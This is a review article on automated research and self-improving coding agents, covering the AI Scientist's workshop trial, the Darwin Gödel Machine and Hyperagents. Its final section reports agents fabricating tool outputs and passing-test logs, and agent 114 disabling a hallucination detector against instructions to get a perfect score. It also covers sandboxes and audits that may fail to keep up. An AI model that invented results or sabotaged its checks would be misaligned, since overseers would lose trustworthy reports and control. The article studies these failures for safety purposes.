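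Beel and colleagues' evaluation covered one topic and one template, and it used GPT-4o, which was not the system's best model. In Lu and colleagues' own tests on the diffusion template, GPT-4o completed 16 papers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 37. Still, many of the evaluation's findings agree with the faults Lu and colleagues list, which include invented results, subtle coding errors and missed prior work. The developers advise against taking the system's papers at face value and suggest treating them as hints for researchers to follow up. Yamada and colleagues cite the evaluation as related work but do not reply to its findings. Their version of the system did remove the template, which Beel and colleagues had called a serious limit on the system's autonomy.

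### The workshop trial

For the human test, the team chose "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on informative negative results in deep learning. ICLR's leadership and the workshop organisers agreed to the trial, and UBC's research ethics board approved it. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers. Yamada and colleagues also write that reviewers learned of the experiment only afterwards, which may refer to its details. The team arranged in advance to withdraw any paper that passed, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had rules for AI-generated research.

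Nobody edited the ideas, code or text of the three submitted papers, but people selected them at every stage, and Lu and colleagues give the counts.

| Paper | Ideas to choose from | Experiment runs | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The 2025 report had mentioned only about 40 ideas in total. For the third paper, people also rewrote the prompt to favour practical applications and chose real-world datasets.

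The selectors checked that ideas suited the workshop and were feasible, that the code ran and tested the hypothesis, and that the papers had working citations and figures. According to Yamada and colleagues, the selectors also chose the final write-ups for "overall coherence and scientific quality". The team noted that this work is much of what a supervisor does. UBC nonetheless says in *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) that the system can take a project from start to finish "all without the assistance of humans".

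Lu and colleagues answer that the three papers would have existed without any filtering, alongside many others and at greater total cost. The system would indeed have written them, but someone would still have had to find the good ones. The trial was designed to test whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, so it doesn't show how often an unselected paper would pass.

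One of the three papers passed, with scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of the workshop's 43 submissions, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two did not pass, and the team withdrew all three.

Passing was not a high bar. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so if three average papers had independent chances, the probability of at least one acceptance would be

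$$1-(1-0.7)^3 = 0.973$$

or about 97%. Even papers with only a 21% chance each would produce at least one acceptance half the time. Three average papers would also be expected to yield about two acceptances, and the AI Scientist had one.

The successful paper tested a way to help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, and the task was simple arithmetic. The method penalised large changes between the network's representations of successive inputs. It did not help and sometimes made learning harder. The reviewers liked the clear negative result but wanted a better reason for expecting the method to work.

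The team's own inspection found more serious problems. About 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, because the code drew both sets at random without checking for duplicates. Such a test is a poor measure of how well a network handles new combinations, so the negative result is unreliable too. The paper's description could also mislead readers into thinking that the penalty applied to the network's internal memory, when it applied to the input representations. The reviewer who gave the 7 made this mistake in their summary. One of the reviewers who gave a 6 chose a confidence rating that means they quite likely missed central parts of the paper.

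The developers judged that this paper deserved a place at the workshop but that none of the three papers met the standard of ICLR's main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. The trial showed that the system could write a paper that persuaded workshop reviewers. It is weaker evidence that the system can do sound research, since the reviewers did not report the duplicated data and the team found it only by reading the code.

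### Sakana's Agentic Scientist

In October 2026, five Sakana researchers released a successor without co-authors from Oxford or UBC. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several coding agents investigate different hypotheses in parallel and share what they learn. Before an experiment, one agent writes down a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a checklist for judging the work. A second agent then runs the experiment and must provide evidence for each item. Other agents design ablations and check the paper's numbers against the recorded results.

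Several of these steps address faults in the earlier versions. For example, when the system drafts a task itself, it checks that the final test uses different data from the search. This check could have prevented the kind of overlap found in the workshop paper.

A development version helped to write a paper for ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, on training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method for working out how to adjust a network. It was the only paper the team submitted, and the conference accepted it as a talk. People collaborated with the system, which automated parts of the research using existing papers or code as background. They made limited edits and checked the work before submission. The 2025 trial allowed no edits, so comparing the two acceptances can't show how much the system's independent work has improved.

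The team also ran the system without human help on machine learning problems. One run produced an optimization method that matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard human-designed method, on five of seven simulated control tasks not used in its training. Lange and colleagues say they designed the system to let people steer it because fully autonomous agents still explore too narrow a range of ideas and tend to settle for small improvements.

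### More papers than people can check

Lu and colleagues warned in *Nature* that automated paper writing could overwhelm peer review and let people inflate their research records. Sakana watermarks the system's papers and recommends that others do the same. The developers suggest that better automated reviewers could eventually help, for example by filtering out flawed work before people read it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues, partly from experiments, that today's AI systems should not write reviews.

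## Controlled experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code

Programming tasks come with automatic tests, whereas the AI Scientist's papers needed reviewers. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) could therefore score every version of their agent the same way. They could then remove one component and rerun the whole search to test whether an agent that rewrites itself improves faster than one rewritten by a fixed program.

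### From proof to testing

The original Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described in theory, combines a program that acts in the world with a program that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code and its environment, and with a utility function such as expected future reward:

$$u(s,\text{Env}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\,\Big|\,s,\text{Env}\right]$$

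Here $s$ is the machine's state, Env is the state of its environment, $r$ is the reward at each step and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. The machine switches to a new program only after its proof searcher finds a proof that switching now gives higher utility than keeping the current code, even allowing for the option of finding a better rewrite later. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

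Schmidhuber acknowledged that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful rewrites may have no proof, and that a real machine would also miss those whose proofs take too long to find. Zhang and colleagues raised the more practical objection that nobody knows how to prove in advance whether a change will help. An extra testing tool, for example, might help one language model and confuse another, depending on how each was trained. Their agent therefore makes the change first and then takes a programming test. This gives up Schmidhuber's guarantee, because a change can raise the score and still do harm that the test doesn't measure.

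### One cycle of the search

The first agent is a language model with two simple tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each cycle begins by drawing a parent from the archive at random, with unequal chances. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its test tasks and already has $n_i$ children that can edit code, its weight and its chance of selection are

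$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},\qquad p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has rarely used. In an archive of three agents, the chances might look like this:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
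| C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |

Agent C has the best score, but B is the likeliest parent because it has no children yet.

Next, OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code to produce a child, which is then tested on the benchmark. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

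The o1 model's input also includes the benchmark's private tests, so its proposals could in principle leak answers. Zhang and colleagues prompted the model to propose improvements that would help with any project, and they found no sign of leaked answers in the logs or code changes.

The foundation models, the search rules and the step in which o1 diagnoses failures all stay fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between improving a model's parameters and improving its "scaffold", which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. The DGM improves only the scaffold.

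### Scores after 80 rounds

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. Every new agent attempted 10 tasks, and those that could edit code attempted 50 more. Agents that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two attempted more tasks, for a total of 200. The second benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages, and the search used at most 60 of its tasks.

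After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the subset used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figure is the better estimate because the search selected agents for doing well on the subset.

Luck alone can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's measured gain of 30 percentage points. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how much picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. With 100 equally good agents, the top score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high. If the agents really solve 20% of tasks, that is about 13 percentage points on a 60-task test and 7 on a 200-task test.

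Most of the useful changes were ordinary software engineering. The agents learned to view part of a file, to replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The winning agent came from a lineage whose scores fell below the parent's at rounds 4 and 56 before rising again.

The best agent scored 50% on SWE-bench, which roughly matched the leading open-source agent with checked results but did not match the best closed-source agents. That score is now long out of date as a measure of what coding agents can do. By October 2025, another self-improving system had reached 61.4% on all 500 tasks with a small model, GPT-5-mini, and models have become much stronger since.

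### Removing one component at a time

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset | Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive; always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

The second row shows a test of self-improvement in which the first agent wrote every change. SWE-bench scores still rose by 19 points, almost two thirds of the full system's gain. Letting improved agents write the changes added another 11 points and raised the share of child agents that could still edit code. The increase in that share is more direct evidence of better self-editing than the benchmark score.

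The version without an archive is a weak baseline because one bad edit handicaps all later ones. The version that always edits the highest-scoring agent is a fairer comparison, and it scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. This supports keeping weaker agents so that later agents can be built from them.

How far to trust these gaps depends on how much results vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They report no repeats for the ablations or for SWE-bench, where one run of the full system took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The version without self-improvement and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each. All three ran for 80 rounds, so the comparison doesn't show what the two simpler versions would have achieved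 with the full system's budget. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), which covers a broader class of systems that design agents, concludes that their performance gains rarely justify the cost.

The second row also doesn't by itself show that the agents became better improvers. Chen and colleagues point out that the two searches soon have different agents to work on, and some agents may be easier to improve than others. They prefer a test in which an earlier and a later improver get the same starting agent and the same budget. The DGM paper has no such test. Chen and colleagues found that only four of 26 studies claiming a better improver ran one.

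### Transfer to other models and tasks

| Where the agent evolved | New test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
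| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well. On Polyglot, which it had not evolved on, it came within two points of the agent that had. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred much worse. Its advantage was little more than a point with either Claude model, and it gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench. If that test used the usual 200 tasks, the gain is nine tasks, about one standard error.

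Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of general skill, which is fair for the SWE-bench agent. But the Polyglot agent seems to have learned much that helped only with o3-mini or with Polyglot's mostly single-file tasks. Its skills transferred better between programming languages. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well on the other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

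### Do better coders make better improvers?

The DGM's design assumes that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves, since editing an agent is itself a programming task. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2025) tested a related prediction by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants in the family trees that searches had produced. For the DGM, the correlation, weighted by the number of tests each agent had taken, was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. An agent's own score explained only about 8% to 15% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

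Some of that weakness may be noise, because the search tests many agents on few tasks. The best descendant's score is also an imperfect measure of skill at self-editing, because it depends on luck and on how many children an agent gets. Still, the result is a problem for any search that uses benchmark scores to judge future promise. It also strengthens the case for keeping an archive, since a weak agent may have strong descendants.

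Wang and colleagues' own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses parents by the pooled success rate of an agent and all its descendants. This rate correlated at 0.778 and 0.626 with the best descendant's score, after the team excluded the results most closely tied to that score. The new system and the DGM started from the same agent and had 800 task attempts each. The new system reached 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The new system's advantage in speed was clearer, as it used 517 CPU-hours and the DGM used 1,231.

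### Hyperagents

The DGM's assumption that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own code doesn't hold outside programming. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also wanted to remove the fixed diagnosis step. They released the paper in March and revised it in November.

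A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can also edit itself, so the improvement procedure can change. Its first instruction is to modify any part of the code. The archive remains, and in the main experiments people still set the rules for testing agents and choosing parents.

Across five runs on Polyglot, the new system's median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the search subset and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. These gains are similar to the original DGM's, although the new system has no diagnosis step written for coding.

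The team also tested agents on two other kinds of task, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tests.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM customised by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
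| Hyperagents, meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents significantly outperformed the original DGM and the version with a frozen procedure, but not the customised DGM, so the editable procedure did about as well as human tailoring. The first agent's scores of zero exaggerate the progress, because it failed on paper decisions by answering in the wrong format.

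The most informative experiment moved hyperagents from these two domains to a third, the grading of solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The team froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better task agent. The median gain was 0.0 for the original meta agents and 0.630 for the transferred hyperagents. Chen and colleagues objected that an earlier version of this test moved the task agent along with the meta agent, so either could have caused the gain. In the November version, moving only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, and moving only the task agent gave 0.100.

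This is close to the test that Chen and colleagues recommend, and is much better evidence than the DGM's ablation that an agent has become better at making improvements. The meta agents had built tools for themselves, including a record of scores across generations and a memory of what had worked. It is still unclear whether the budgets were equal because, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes, an equal number of generations need not mean an equal cost. The first task agent also scored zero again because of its answer format, so part of the transferred skill may be knowing to fix that early.

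The evidence that gains compound is weaker. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting afresh reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. Earlier experience seems to have sped up early progress more than it raised final scores. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a test of another system in which an updated improver and the original improver began from the same starting point. The updated one added 7.2 points to an agent's average score, and the original added 4.9.

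### Invented test results and objective hacking

The DGM's agents ran in isolated sandboxes with time limits and restricted web access. They could edit only their own Python code, and the archive recorded every change and which agent had made it. Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour, but they found agents inventing test results.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case it produced a log of six passing tests that had never run. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, such logs became part of the agent's context, and the agent continued as if its changes had passed the tests.

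The researchers tried to use the DGM to stop agents from inventing tool use. They wrote a detector for this fault, hid its code from the agents and ran a 150-round search that rewarded agents for avoiding the fault. Agent 96 partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, but the fault remained. It had disabled something the detector relied on, against explicit instructions, which is called objective hacking. The researchers found this by reading the recorded code changes. Hacking was more common when the agents could see the detector's code.

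The records worked because someone read them and the edit was easy to understand, but those conditions may not last. Zhang and colleagues warn in *Hyperagents* that self-modifying systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that sandboxes and similar safeguards may come under strain as the systems grow more capable.

### Safety as a target for self-improvement

In 2020, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described the underlying difficulty in *Open questions in creating safe open-ended AI* as a tension between control and creativity. An open-ended search is valuable because it finds things its designers didn't think of, but this also makes it hard for them to rule out bad results in advance. The DGM's developers kept control of the search procedure and let the agent change its own code. Hyperagents can change more of the system, including, in preliminary experiments, how the search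 chooses parents.

When Sakana AI announced its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, it reported similar problems in its wider work, with searches drifting away from familiar conditions and agents evading constraints. It promised to build "verifiable safeguards" into its self-improvement loops from the start, but the announcement doesn't describe them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-improvement could also make AI safer. If the score rewarded honesty or transparency, the search might find safeguards that people had missed, as agent 96 did to some extent. They also suggest keeping one part of the system that the agent cannot edit and that can evaluate and stop the rest.

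The researchers themselves raise the main objection to their method. If a benchmark leaves out something important, each generation may inherit and enlarge a fault that the score doesn't penalise, while the code becomes harder to understand. Adding safety to the score helps only if the score measures safety well. In the experiment on hallucinated tool use it didn't, and a search that kept only the highest scorer would have chosen agent 114 over agent 96.
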